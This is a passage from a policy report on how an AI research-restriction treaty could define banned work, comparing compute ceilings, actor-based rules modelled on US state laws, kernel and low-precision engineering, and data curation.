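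Barnett also leaves out the earlier research each paper built on and most of the later work that shows whether an innovation still helps in a large model. He excludes post-training, which has since become a major use of compute. He could not include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and those methods may have needed far larger experiments. Developers also tend to cite their own colleagues, and DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.

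Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, total compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity by a factor of about 2.1. The computing power a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation in this group will use 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about a thousand H100s. Barnett thinks ceilings at those levels might then slow progress, even though they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier training in 2025.

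Researchers at large companies had more chips each year, and Barnett found that those with more hardware also ran larger experiments. Some of the growth in experiment size may therefore come from people using the chips they had, rather than from good ideas taking more compute to find. If so, a ceiling would hinder these researchers less than the trend implies. None of them worked under a ceiling, so the study cannot show whether this is the case.

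Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He says the same of American export controls on chips, since rival countries probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research. His figures support that conclusion for the period he studied, but less well for 2028 and hardly at all for secret methods.

A much lower ceiling would stop more research, but nobody could enforce it. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. The November drafters think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They set their limit at 16 chips partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible. A limit that stopped the transformer paper would have had to cover machines slower than a single modern chip.

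### Dividing an experiment into legal pieces

A ceiling on each run gives researchers a reason to make their runs smaller. Suppose the student wants to test forty versions of her optimizer, using 5 × 10^20 FLOP for each. Together the runs use 2 × 10^22 FLOP, twice the reporting line, but each run uses only one-twentieth of that line.

The November agreement partly addresses this. Its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", so if the forty versions differed only in their settings, an inspector could count them as one run. The student might reply that she had tested forty different optimizers, or that forty runs on eight chips are not large-scale. The agreement does not define how many runs make a search or how similar they have to be.

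A developer could also split one model's training into stages. After pre-training a model with slightly less than 10^24 FLOP, it could do eleven post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 each, nearly doubling the total while keeping every run below its own limit. An inspector could argue that all twelve stages were a single process on the same parameters, and could refuse to approve the later ones because they would be above the reporting line. To avoid reporting them, the developer would need more than a hundred stages, which would take about two years on 16 H100s.

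Article V of the treaty forbids governments from splitting up chips so that they no longer count as a cluster, and forbids anyone from rotating small clusters among sites to defeat monitoring. But Article IV, which sets the limits on training, has no similar clause about splitting a run.

It would be easy to add a rule that combines the compute from successive training of the same model, because the stages share parameters and an inspector could add up their compute. Adding up separate experiments is harder, because the authority would have to decide which ones belonged to the same project, perhaps by asking whether they tested the same idea. That would mean reading code and arguing about topics again, which a scale-based definition was supposed to make unnecessary. A monthly budget avoids that problem by counting every experiment, but it also restricts the hospital's experiments along with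 the student's.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

Researchers can often predict how a method would perform in a large training run without doing one. They train a series of small models, plot the loss against compute, and extend the curve, which is called a scaling law. If both axes are logarithmic, the loss minus its lowest achievable value usually forms a straight line, and a few points are enough to estimate the slope.

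The student could train models with the old optimizer and with hers at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP. The six runs would take about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP in total, less than a quarter of what the agreement allows in one unreported run. Suppose the exponent is 0.10 for the old method and she estimates 0.125 for hers, give or take 0.005. Her central estimate implies that the gain will grow fourfold between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, with a range of 3.2-fold to 4.9-fold. A developer choosing an optimizer could rely on this forecast because every value in the range would lead to the same choice, but an authority applying a precise threshold could not.

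The forecast depends on the curves staying straight well beyond the last measured point, which they may not do. It also depends on her having a good estimate of the floor.

Barnett's list includes two studies of this kind. The study behind the Chinchilla rebalancing used about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, and the one for Llama 3 used about 6.6 × 10^22. If each run had stayed just below 10^22 FLOP, the Chinchilla team could have used the same total in eleven unreported runs and the Llama 3 team in seven. With 16 H100s, the computing would have taken 77 days for Chinchilla and 48 for Llama 3. Of these ceilings, only the monthly budget of 10^21 FLOP would have been a real obstacle, since the Chinchilla study would have used almost nine years of it.

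### Research that needs almost no training

Barnett rated the compute as negligible for 9 of the 36 innovations. Eight of them do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers don't have to train a full model to find out whether it will be as good. They need only run a few steps and check the speed or memory use. The ninth, SentencePiece, is a tool for splitting text into tokens.

ZeRO, for example, reduces the memory needed for training. When a developer divides the training text among many chips, each chip normally keeps a full copy of the optimizer's working numbers. ZeRO divides these numbers among the chips, so that together they can train a much larger model. The result does not depend on training that model to the end, so a ceiling on training compute would not affect the research.

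But ZeRO was tested on hardware equivalent to about 51 H100s, because a method for coordinating many chips is hard to test on a few. Of the nine innovations with negligible compute, five used more than 16 H100-equivalents, and one used about 485. A hardware limit therefore covers some research that every other ceiling misses. Under the November agreement, the limit would only move that research into a monitored data centre. An hour on 51 H100s is far below the reporting threshold, so without Article VIII the inspectors would have no reason to object.

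Theoretical work is even further below any compute ceiling. A mathematician who proves that one optimizer converges faster than another may use no chips.

### Whether ideas have to be tested at scale

Defenders of compute ceilings can answer that having an idea is easier than finding out whether it works at scale. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google, whose experience is that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly, so finding the good ones takes larger experiments. A group that wanted to push the frontier would therefore need a lot of compute, which would make it easier for inspectors to notice. On this view, the student's optimizer is one of hundreds of promising results, and a ceiling stops anyone from finding out which ones to use.

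This is plausible, and it fits Gundlach and colleagues' evidence for gains that change with scale. They suggest that growing compute may have driven more of the measured progress than the discovery of new methods. But the effect's strength is hard to judge. Scher himself writes that the extent to which compute holds back frontier research "is not publicly established", and that studies of automated AI research disagree about it.

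Barnett's list provides a little direct evidence, since it includes both the original paper and later work by DeepSeek for two ideas. For fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply a missing passage, the original experiments used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP and DeepSeek's validation used 8.6 × 10^22, about a third more. For multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict several tokens ahead, the original paper used 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP and DeepSeek's work on its own version used 1.7 × 10^23. Both later tests were well above the reporting line, which supports the defenders, but below the 10^24 prohibition. But both examples come from one company, and both ideas already took a lot of compute in the original papers, so they are weak evidence of how much is needed to validate an idea that took little, like the transformer.

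The scale at which an idea has to work also depends on the treaty's training limit. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP has good reason to distrust an experiment of 10^22, which is ten thousand times smaller. If the largest legal run is 10^24, the experiment is only a hundred times smaller. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that governments would have to lower the limit as methods improved. With a limit of 10^23, an unreported experiment could be a tenth the size of the largest legal run, so its results would need little further validation at larger scale.

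A developer could also skip the intermediate tests and try the new method in the largest run it was allowed. It would lose the compute if the method failed, but it would not have broken any rule. The November agreement's whitelist blocks this, but a definition based purely on scale could not include one.

Researchers would probably adapt too. Barnett expects that if compute were scarce, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and turn to innovations that take less compute to develop and are more useful for small models. Those innovations would do the most to weaken a cap on training.

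## Restricting by who does the research

A compute ceiling sets the same limit for a hospital and for OpenAI, but under an actor-based definition, only developers that governments license or designate have to limit their research. A student with eight rented chips could work on any optimizer she liked. She would only need to check beforehand that her university was not on the list.

Three American states already have legal tests that identify such developers. Their laws require safety plans and incident reports and do not limit research, but a drafter could borrow the tests.

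### How three states define a frontier developer

California's law, reproduced in an online archive as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines frontier developers by the models they train. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. It counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

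The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two figures. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The figures also appear in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the version one chamber sent to the other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed that act in July 2026 and that it adds yearly audits by independent firms.

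New York exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that California has no such exemption. The difference hardly matters at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because few universities could afford that much compute, but it would matter a great deal if a treaty used the same wording with a threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

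Other details would cause trouble in a research treaty. New York and Illinois define a "person" as a nongovernmental body, so a national laboratory would not count as a frontier developer. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would not count as a large frontier developer. New York's earlier text also covered models distilled from larger ones, according to the National Law Review, but the amended definition omits them.

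Even the verb tense could matter. California and New York cover a person who "has trained" a frontier model, while the Illinois text covers one who "trains" it. If a treaty banned all training runs above 10^24 FLOP, nobody could legally train a frontier model. The California and New York wording would still cover every company that had trained one before the ban, but the Illinois wording might cover nobody.

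### The case for regulating developers

California's legislature wanted to address risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The law places most of its duties on large developers as organisations, which must publish how they secure their model weights, manage the risks of using their own models internally and make sure that staff follow these procedures. These practices continue from one model to the next. A rule for the company can cover its work from the start, including research that never leads to a release, which a rule triggered by a model's release would miss.

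The California law also requires a state department to review these definitions every year and consider several criteria, including whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A definition of restricted research needs much the same qualities, and an actor-based test does well on all three. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP is hard to hide.

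The test is worse at covering all the research that matters. The legislature concedes that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

### What a designated developer has to stop

After designating a company, the authority still has to specify which of the company's projects must stop. A large developer may also work on translation, advertising and protein models. The authority could restrict all machine learning research at the company, which would be easy to understand but would also stop the safety team's research. If the student took a job there, she would have to give up an X-ray project that she could have continued at her university. A narrower restriction would have to describe the forbidden work, so the drafter would still have to choose between defining it by effects, by a list or by scale.

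Scher uses the actor test for a more limited purpose, which is to decide which organisations inspectors visit. A separate definition determines what the inspectors look for. He calls an organisation high-risk if it is relatively likely to do important restricted research, either because its legitimate work is similar or because it has the expertise and resources. Such organisations, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, would probably have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. They could continue serving existing models but could not do frontier capabilities research.

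That separate definition has to be clear to ordinary employees. Scher proposes, for example, that five or more people from different divisions of a high-risk organisation periodically sign a statement that no restricted research is under way or planned. An engineer could not honestly sign without knowing whether a new tokenizer counted as restricted research.

OpenAI drew two boundaries of this kind for itself in 2026. One was a two-week pause, announced in August, in "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning for its latest models. This boundary depended on the purpose of a training run, and a run for a product can use the same algorithm, tasks and chips as a run for research, so only the company could say which was which.

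In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, which covered all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its "most capable models". (A model uses tools when it operates other software, such as a web browser.) According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. An inspector could check compliance with this pause more easily, because any training run on a named model would violate it, whatever the run's purpose. But the pause also stopped evaluations, including those that might have shown whether the models were safe. As worded, it still allowed OpenAI's researchers to test a new optimizer on a small model, and much algorithmic progress begins with tests like that.

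OpenAI was responding to safety problems and was not trying to define capability research. It could also use loose wording because it interpreted the words itself. "Most capable models" might mean one model or five, and a company facing fines would argue that it means one.

### Where DeepSeek's methods came from

An actor-based rule works best if the designated developers produce most of the ideas they use, but DeepSeek produced only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. Other companies produced 9, and academic researchers produced 3.

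Even the five are not all original to DeepSeek. Two of them, its validation of fill-in-the-middle training and its version of multi-token prediction, are based on ideas from elsewhere. The other three are two changes to the model's architecture and a way of spreading work evenly among the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

A rule that designated only DeepSeek would not have covered the other twelve innovations. Designating every large developer would have covered more of them, since 29 of the catalogue's 36 innovations came from industry. But not all of these companies were frontier developers. DeepSeek's list includes a British company's numerical format and a Singaporean company's method for dividing training among chips. The 7 academic innovations include AdamW and FlashAttention. The 10^26 test would not have covered Google when its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, because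 nobody had yet trained a model with anywhere near that much compute.

The true share of in-house ideas may be even lower, since developers tend to cite their own colleagues. But companies that keep their methods secret may get more of their ideas from their own staff, and an actor-based rule would restrict those companies more effectively than it would have restricted DeepSeek.

### Subsidiaries, contractors and people who leave

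A designated developer could also move its research to someone the rule does not cover. The state laws only partly address this. They count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share an owner with it, but a subsidiary that studied optimizers and never trained a frontier model would not itself be a frontier developer. A research treaty would have to extend the restriction to affiliates, and even then the developer could move the research to a spin-off in which it held a minority stake without formal control.

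New York's act would be of limited help in finding the spin-off. It bars a large developer from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement, which is about as close as these laws come to requiring a licence. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, but the act does not require it to list the companies in which it owns a share.

Contractors are easier to deal with than universities. The November agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids governments to fund or procure banned research, and a licence could forbid a developer to pay others for work that it may not do itself. Such a rule would be harder to apply if a developer gave a professor free computing time and asked for nothing in return, and the professor then published a better optimizer. New York exempts academic research regardless of who pays for it or later uses it. California's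 law sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, to give researchers more access to compute. If a treaty restricted companies and exempted universities, clusters like that would be the obvious place for the restricted research to continue.

A rule that covers only companies would miss employees who leave and take their knowledge with them, so Scher and colleagues propose that governments monitor where people who once worked on restricted topics are employed. They also suggest paying such people to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did from 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. Paying them seems more humane than surveillance, and possibly more effective, since an agreement would put many AI researchers out of work. Tracking individuals from job to job, however, would extend the rule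 to some people outside the designated companies.

Open-source groups have little revenue and may not even be legal entities. New York and Illinois could still treat one as a "person", because their definitions include a group of people acting in concert. But such a group rarely has the compute to train a frontier model. If it fine-tunes a large model that somebody else released, the California and New York wording appears to exclude it, because a frontier developer must have used the required compute itself. Scher expects that if academics and poorly funded researchers who defy a ban make any progress, it will be slow, need many contributors, or come through a new paradigm. Open-source groups might do better under an actor-based rule, because they would be working legally and could recruit in public.

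### How many people the rule would have to cover

Scher and colleagues estimated how many people governments might need to watch. The estimate depends on how much skill a person needs to be counted.

| Who counts | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief, and one research head's guess of under 150 people he would trust to build a frontier model |
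| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 credited contributors to six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
| People who attend leading AI conferences | About 70,000 | None stated |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Up to tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing website and students of an online course |

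In his later paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. An actor-based rule for the leading companies would cover only about 5,000 people and would leave out the student. A rule for everyone who attends the main conferences would designate 14 times as many, most of whom will never produce anything as important as AdamW.

These estimates may not be useful for long. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A small company with a capable enough model could then do the work of a much larger staff. The authority could not detect this from the company's revenue or headcount, so it would have to designate organisations by the models they can run.

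### Stopping an idea when a developer adopts it

Defenders of an actor-based rule can reply that outside ideas matter only when a large developer uses them. The student could publish her optimizer, and the authority would step in if a designated company tried to train a large model with it. The November agreement's whitelist of approved techniques already works this way for larger runs. Universities could then remain unrestricted, and officials would not have to guess which of thousands of papers might matter.

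DeepSeek's record gives this reply some support. The company ran its own large experiments on fill-in-the-middle training and multi-token prediction instead of just copying the original papers, and an inspector there could have noticed those experiments. An idea that takes less compute to test, such as a better optimizer setting, would be easier to adopt unnoticed.

But restricting adoption does not stop the ideas from accumulating. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, any government that left the agreement after five years could immediately use the published research for a 243-fold gain. The compute needed to match a model trained at the 10^24 FLOP limit would fall to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars, could then adopt the ideas without being a large developer.

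Progress would probably be slower than that if the largest developers had to stop their own research. Suppose only the academic share of innovations, 7 in 36, continued and the rate of progress (measured in logarithms) shrank in proportion. Efficiency would then improve by a factor of about 1.24 a year, and the same hundredfold fall would take about 22 years. This calculation is crude because it weights every innovation equally and assumes that the rule stops all research in industry. If smaller companies could also continue their research, as the state laws are meant to allow, the fall would take between 4 and 22 years. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades.

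## GPU kernels, compilers and low-precision arithmetic

Some efficiency research makes chips run the same training method faster. The hardware completes more operations per second, but the model learns no more from each one. Whether this counts as capability research depends mostly on what the compute limit measures.

### What a kernel and a compiler do

AI developers train models mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of small calculations at once. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. It loads numbers from memory, computes with them and writes the results back. A compiler translates the researcher's code into instructions for the chip. It can also merge several simple kernels into one, so the chip loads the same numbers once instead of several times.

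GPUs often take longer to load data than to compute with it. The main memory of Nvidia's A100 holds at least 40 gigabytes and delivers up to 2 terabytes per second, according to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022). The memory next to the processing units is roughly ten times faster but holds only about 20 megabytes in total.

Attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with each other, suffers badly from this. For a text of N tokens it computes an N × N table of scores, turns each row into weights with a function called softmax, and uses the weights to combine information from the tokens. The standard program writes the whole table to main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory and never stores all of it. The difficulty is that softmax needs a sum over the entire row:

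weight i = e^(xᵢ − m) / ℓ, where ℓ = Σ e^(xⱼ − m)

Here the x's are the scores in the row and m is the largest of them. The kernel gets around this by keeping a running maximum and a running sum. If the blocks so far gave m₁ and ℓ₁, and the next block gives m₂ and ℓ₂, then

m = max(m₁, m₂)

ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) × ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) × ℓ₂

The kernel rescales its partial result in the same way. After the last block it has the same answer as the standard program, apart from rounding. During training it also recalculates scores that the standard program would have stored, which adds arithmetic. When Dao and colleagues tested FlashAttention on a GPT-2 model, it did 13 per cent more arithmetic than the standard program (75.2 billion operations instead of 66.6 billion). But it moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and was 5.7 times as fast, finishing in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

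### Three meanings of efficiency

"Efficiency" can refer to the FLOP a method needs to reach a given capability, to hardware utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves), or to the time or money each FLOP costs. For a training run,

time = FLOP needed ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

The student's optimizer reduces the FLOP needed. A better kernel raises utilisation, and a faster chip raises peak throughput. Both the kernel and the chip make each FLOP cheaper if the hourly cost per chip stays the same.

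Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the November agreement leaves unmonitored, have a combined peak of 16 × 990 × 10^12, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation they take 5.0 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and at 60 per cent they take 3.3 years. Scher and colleagues allow a week for 10^22 FLOP, which would require full utilisation, so a real run would take longer.

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the better kernel lets the developer finish training the same model twenty months sooner. Under a cap of 16 chips, it raises the training possible in a year from 2 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the same gain as using eight chips beyond the cap.

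Kernels also make it harder for an inspector to check compliance with a FLOP cap, because they affect utilisation. An inspector who estimates FLOP from chip-hours and assumes 40 per cent utilisation will miss a third of the operations if the developer achieves 60 per cent. Assuming 100 per cent would avoid undercounting, but it would overstate the FLOP of most runs by honest developers by a factor of about two.

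A faster kernel can also lead developers to build different models. FlashAttention's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the standard program's grows with its square. Dao and colleagues could therefore train on longer sequences, which improved GPT-2's predictions and produced the first transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,000 tokens. The extra operations for longer sequences would still count towards a FLOP cap, but the kernel made them practical.

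### Training with fewer bits

A chip can also work faster if each number uses fewer bits. Developers have commonly trained language models with 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers (FP8) as on 16-bit ones, and some newer chips also support 4-bit formats. Shorter formats are less accurate. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so developers give small groups of numbers a shared scale and use a longer format for the steps most sensitive to error.

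DeepSeek-V3 used FP8 for much of its training. Sanderson and colleagues report that the training took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1-405B, which performs similarly or worse. Most of that gap probably has other causes, since DeepSeek-V3 also used a mixture of experts and a more efficient form of attention.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) isolates the effect of the format better. It compares a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format, with an FP8 version. The 4-bit model's loss stayed close to the FP8 model's, becoming slightly worse only late in training, and its scores on other tests matched the FP8 model's. Using higher precision for a small final part of training narrowed the gap in loss.

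This is good evidence for one model, but the method is not yet routine. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares 4-bit recipes only on medium-sized models. Rounding errors can also build up until training breaks down. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) investigates such failures in training with FlashAttention.

### Counting operations or counting bits

A cap on FLOP has to specify whether a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Scher and colleagues use the higher of two counts, the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in the format used. Their draft does not define "equivalent", but if it means adjusting for bit length, a 32-bit operation counts as two, while an 8-bit or 4-bit operation still counts as one.

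The same draft measures chips differently. Its Total Processing Performance multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840 in 16-bit arithmetic, and about the same in FP8, because it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The table shows what a cluster at the 16-chip limit could do if its speed doubled each time the bit length halved. (H100s do not have this speed in 4-bit arithmetic, but newer chips with the same total score could.)

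| Format | Peak operations per second | Time for 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation | FLOP under the draft's rule | FLOP if weighted by bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^16 | 5.0 years | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 3.2 × 10^16 | 2.5 years | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |
| 4-bit | 6.3 × 10^16 | 1.25 years | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

The draft's rule is right for a cap on training. If a 4-bit run produces nearly the same model as an 8-bit run with the same number of operations, capability depends on that number, and weighting operations by bits would let a developer perform four times as many under the same cap. The 12-billion-parameter run used about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, close to the prohibition threshold. Weighting by bits would have reduced its count to about 1.8 × 10^23.

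Research on number formats weakens the chip limit on unmonitored clusters, though it leaves the FLOP cap intact. A cluster can stay at 16 H100-equivalents while its owner switches to numbers with fewer bits and trains up to four times as fast.

### Kernels written by AI

Expert teams take months to write state-of-the-art kernels for each new generation of chips, and AI systems have begun to do some of this work. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 32 per cent speed-up of a FlashAttention kernel by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly modifies programs with a language model and keeps the better versions.

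Chen, Ye and colleagues at Nvidia (2026, *AVO*) gave a general-purpose coding agent seven days to improve the attention kernel for the company's B200 chip. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tried more than 500 ideas without human help. Its kernel was up to 10.5 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4, which experts had written for that generation of chips, and up to 3.5 per cent faster than Nvidia's own library. One of the two kinds of attention tested showed no gain beyond measurement noise on shorter sequences.

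The kernel reached 1,668 trillion operations per second, about 74 per cent of the peak that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for the chip. Further work on this operation, at this precision, could make it at most 1.35 times faster.

Oliaro and colleagues got larger gains by having a person ask their agent short questions when it was stuck. The kernels were on average 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on an older chip and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on a newer one, although the second figure fell to 1.10 on real workloads. An agent with more tools but no human questions stalled at half of FlashAttention-3's speed. For comparison, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3 per cent over FlashAttention-4, with a slight slowdown in one of the four cases.

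These figures are for single operations, and a whole training run gains less. If an operation takes a share s of the running time and becomes k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If the code being improved takes 20 per cent of the running time (s = 0.2) and becomes 1.46 times faster (k = 1.46), the overall speed-up is only 1.07. *FastKernels* (2026) found a similar drop with AI-written kernels, whose individual speed-ups of 1.6 to 6.6 shrank to at most 1.25 when they ran inside complete models. Only 20 per cent of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), none of six leading coding agents matched the kernel already in use, though a specialised agent built for the study did on two attention operations.

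Average speed-ups can also mislead, because a few enormous results can inflate the mean. *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports a mean speed-up of 22x on one set of tasks, but the geometric mean, which such results distort less, is 2.7x. A treaty with a threshold for kernel speed-ups would have to specify which average it used.

### Engineering or capability research

A performance engineer could reasonably object to any restriction on this work. Dao and colleagues point out that database, image-processing and linear algebra programs also depend on careful use of fast memory. A compiler that moves less data can help a weather model as well as a chatbot, and the November agreement expressly permits climate modelling. Faster kernels also make existing models cheaper to run, which the agreement allows. The Nvidia agent improved an operation used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

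Oliaro and colleagues say kernels are one of the main influences on how efficiently language models are trained and served. An engineer who raises utilisation from 40 to 60 per cent gives a developer the same benefit as a designer whose chip is 1.5 times as fast, yet the November agreement expressly restricts only the chip designer's work. That difference in treatment is hard to justify when hardware is limited.

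The gains from kernels are limited, however, because utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent. A developer at 40 per cent can gain at most a factor of 2.5. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers might add a factor of 4. Together these would give a factor of 10, or about two years of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate the drafters cite. That is too much for drafters of a hardware limit to ignore, but it is largely a one-time gain, so they could allow for it by setting the limit lower.

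If a treaty exempted kernels as engineering, laboratories would have a reason to describe other research as kernel engineering. For example, the original FlashAttention paper presents both an exact kernel and a "block-sparse" version, which skips parts of the score table and runs two to four times faster than the exact one. The sparse version computes a different function, and finding out which parts a model can do without is architecture research. A laboratory could truthfully record either project as "faster attention kernel" and assign it to people with the title of performance engineer.

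An inspector could ignore the titles and run the old and new programs on the same inputs. If the outputs agreed within a stated rounding error, the change would count as engineering. Oliaro and colleagues already check every candidate kernel roughly this way, against both the original program and a 32-bit calculation. Block-sparse attention would fail this test. So would the student's optimizer, because it updates the parameters differently.

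Low-precision training would often fail the test as well, because its outputs differ by design. Even ordinary kernels now include approximations, such as the one Stashuk and colleagues use for the exponential in softmax. A tolerance loose enough to allow 4-bit arithmetic might also allow a small change to the method, so it would be better for a treaty to approve number formats separately.

### What each definition would restrict

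Whether an effect-based definition covers a kernel depends on the unit used to measure the effect. A rule based on FLOP would permit FlashAttention. Sanderson and colleagues measured a training-time gain of 1.51x in their larger model and 1.28x in their smaller one, so a rule based on chip-hours with a threshold of 1.5x would restrict FlashAttention, but only because of the larger model's result. Most of the AI-written kernels would fall below that threshold if the gain were measured over the whole training run.

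Whether a list-based definition covers this work depends on its wording. The November agreement lists parallelism strategies but not kernels, compilers or number formats, although its catch-all might cover them. Article VIII restricts training methods that dramatically reduce the "computational resources" needed for general-purpose AI, and a lawyer could read "resources" as FLOP or as chips. Adding "kernels" to the list would settle the question but also restrict much ordinary programming. The book's broader treaty would probably cover all of this work.

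A scale-based definition would permit nearly all kernel research, which needs very little training compute. An AI agent that writes kernels may not train anything. Such a definition covers low-precision research more easily, because only a long run shows whether rounding errors build up. Barnett estimates that one of the FP8 papers behind DeepSeek-V3 used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and the 4-bit run used several times more. Under the November agreement, a single run of that size would need approval.

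An actor-based definition would miss many people who do this work. FlashAttention came from academics, and the question-driven kernels came from Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Snowflake. The authority could also designate Nvidia, but both groups released their code, so a frontier developer could install the kernels without doing any research of its own.

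## Data curation, synthetic data and distillation

A better dataset can improve a model without any change to the training code. An inspector who ran the old and new training programs on the same inputs, as a treaty might require for kernels, would get identical outputs. Some researchers think better data explains most of the progress usually called algorithmic, so a definition that covered only code could miss a great deal.

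### How developers improve their data

Developers take much of their pre-training text from the web. They download pages, separate the text from the menus and advertisements, delete duplicates and filter what remains. OpenWebText, a collection from 2019, kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted often enough, which left about 9 billion tokens. Collections like UltraFineWeb, from 2025, are far larger and use more sophisticated filters, such as a classifier that predicts which text will improve a language model.

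The developer then chooses how much web text, code and other material to include in the mix. Strict filtering leaves less text to train on. If a filter keeps 1 per cent of a 10-trillion-token crawl, training on 2.4 trillion tokens requires 24 passes over the remaining 100 billion. Patel and Han point out in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that dozens of passes over the same data give worse results than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

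A developer makes synthetic data by having a model write training examples. The developer might ask the model to solve thousands of mathematics problems, check the answers with a program and keep the correct solutions. Because the check removes wrong answers, a new model trained on this data can be better than the one that wrote it. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. The developer can therefore collect correct solutions to most problems of this difficulty, even though the model usually gets them wrong.

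A reinforcement learning environment consists of tasks, a place to carry them out and a way to score the results. To build one for spreadsheets, a developer writes assignments, sets up a copy of the program for the model to operate, and writes code to check the finished file. The developer then tries the tasks on a model and removes those that are too easy or impossible. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for browsing the web and writing financial models in Excel. Much of the skill may lie in choosing the tasks. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* reports the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that environments have improved mostly because laboratories learned what to build.

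In distillation, a developer collects questions, records a stronger "teacher" model's answers and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. According to Epoch AI, an early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute.

### Changing only the data

Patel and Han's 12.0-fold gain from better data comes from a fairly clean comparison. They trained the same model recipes on text collections from different years, with the same tokenizer and the same limit on the length of each text. At each compute budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. At a typical ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, their largest budget, 10^19 FLOP, would train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Each collection has its own loss scale, so they compared the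 models on ten fairly easy tests instead, mostly multiple-choice questions in English.

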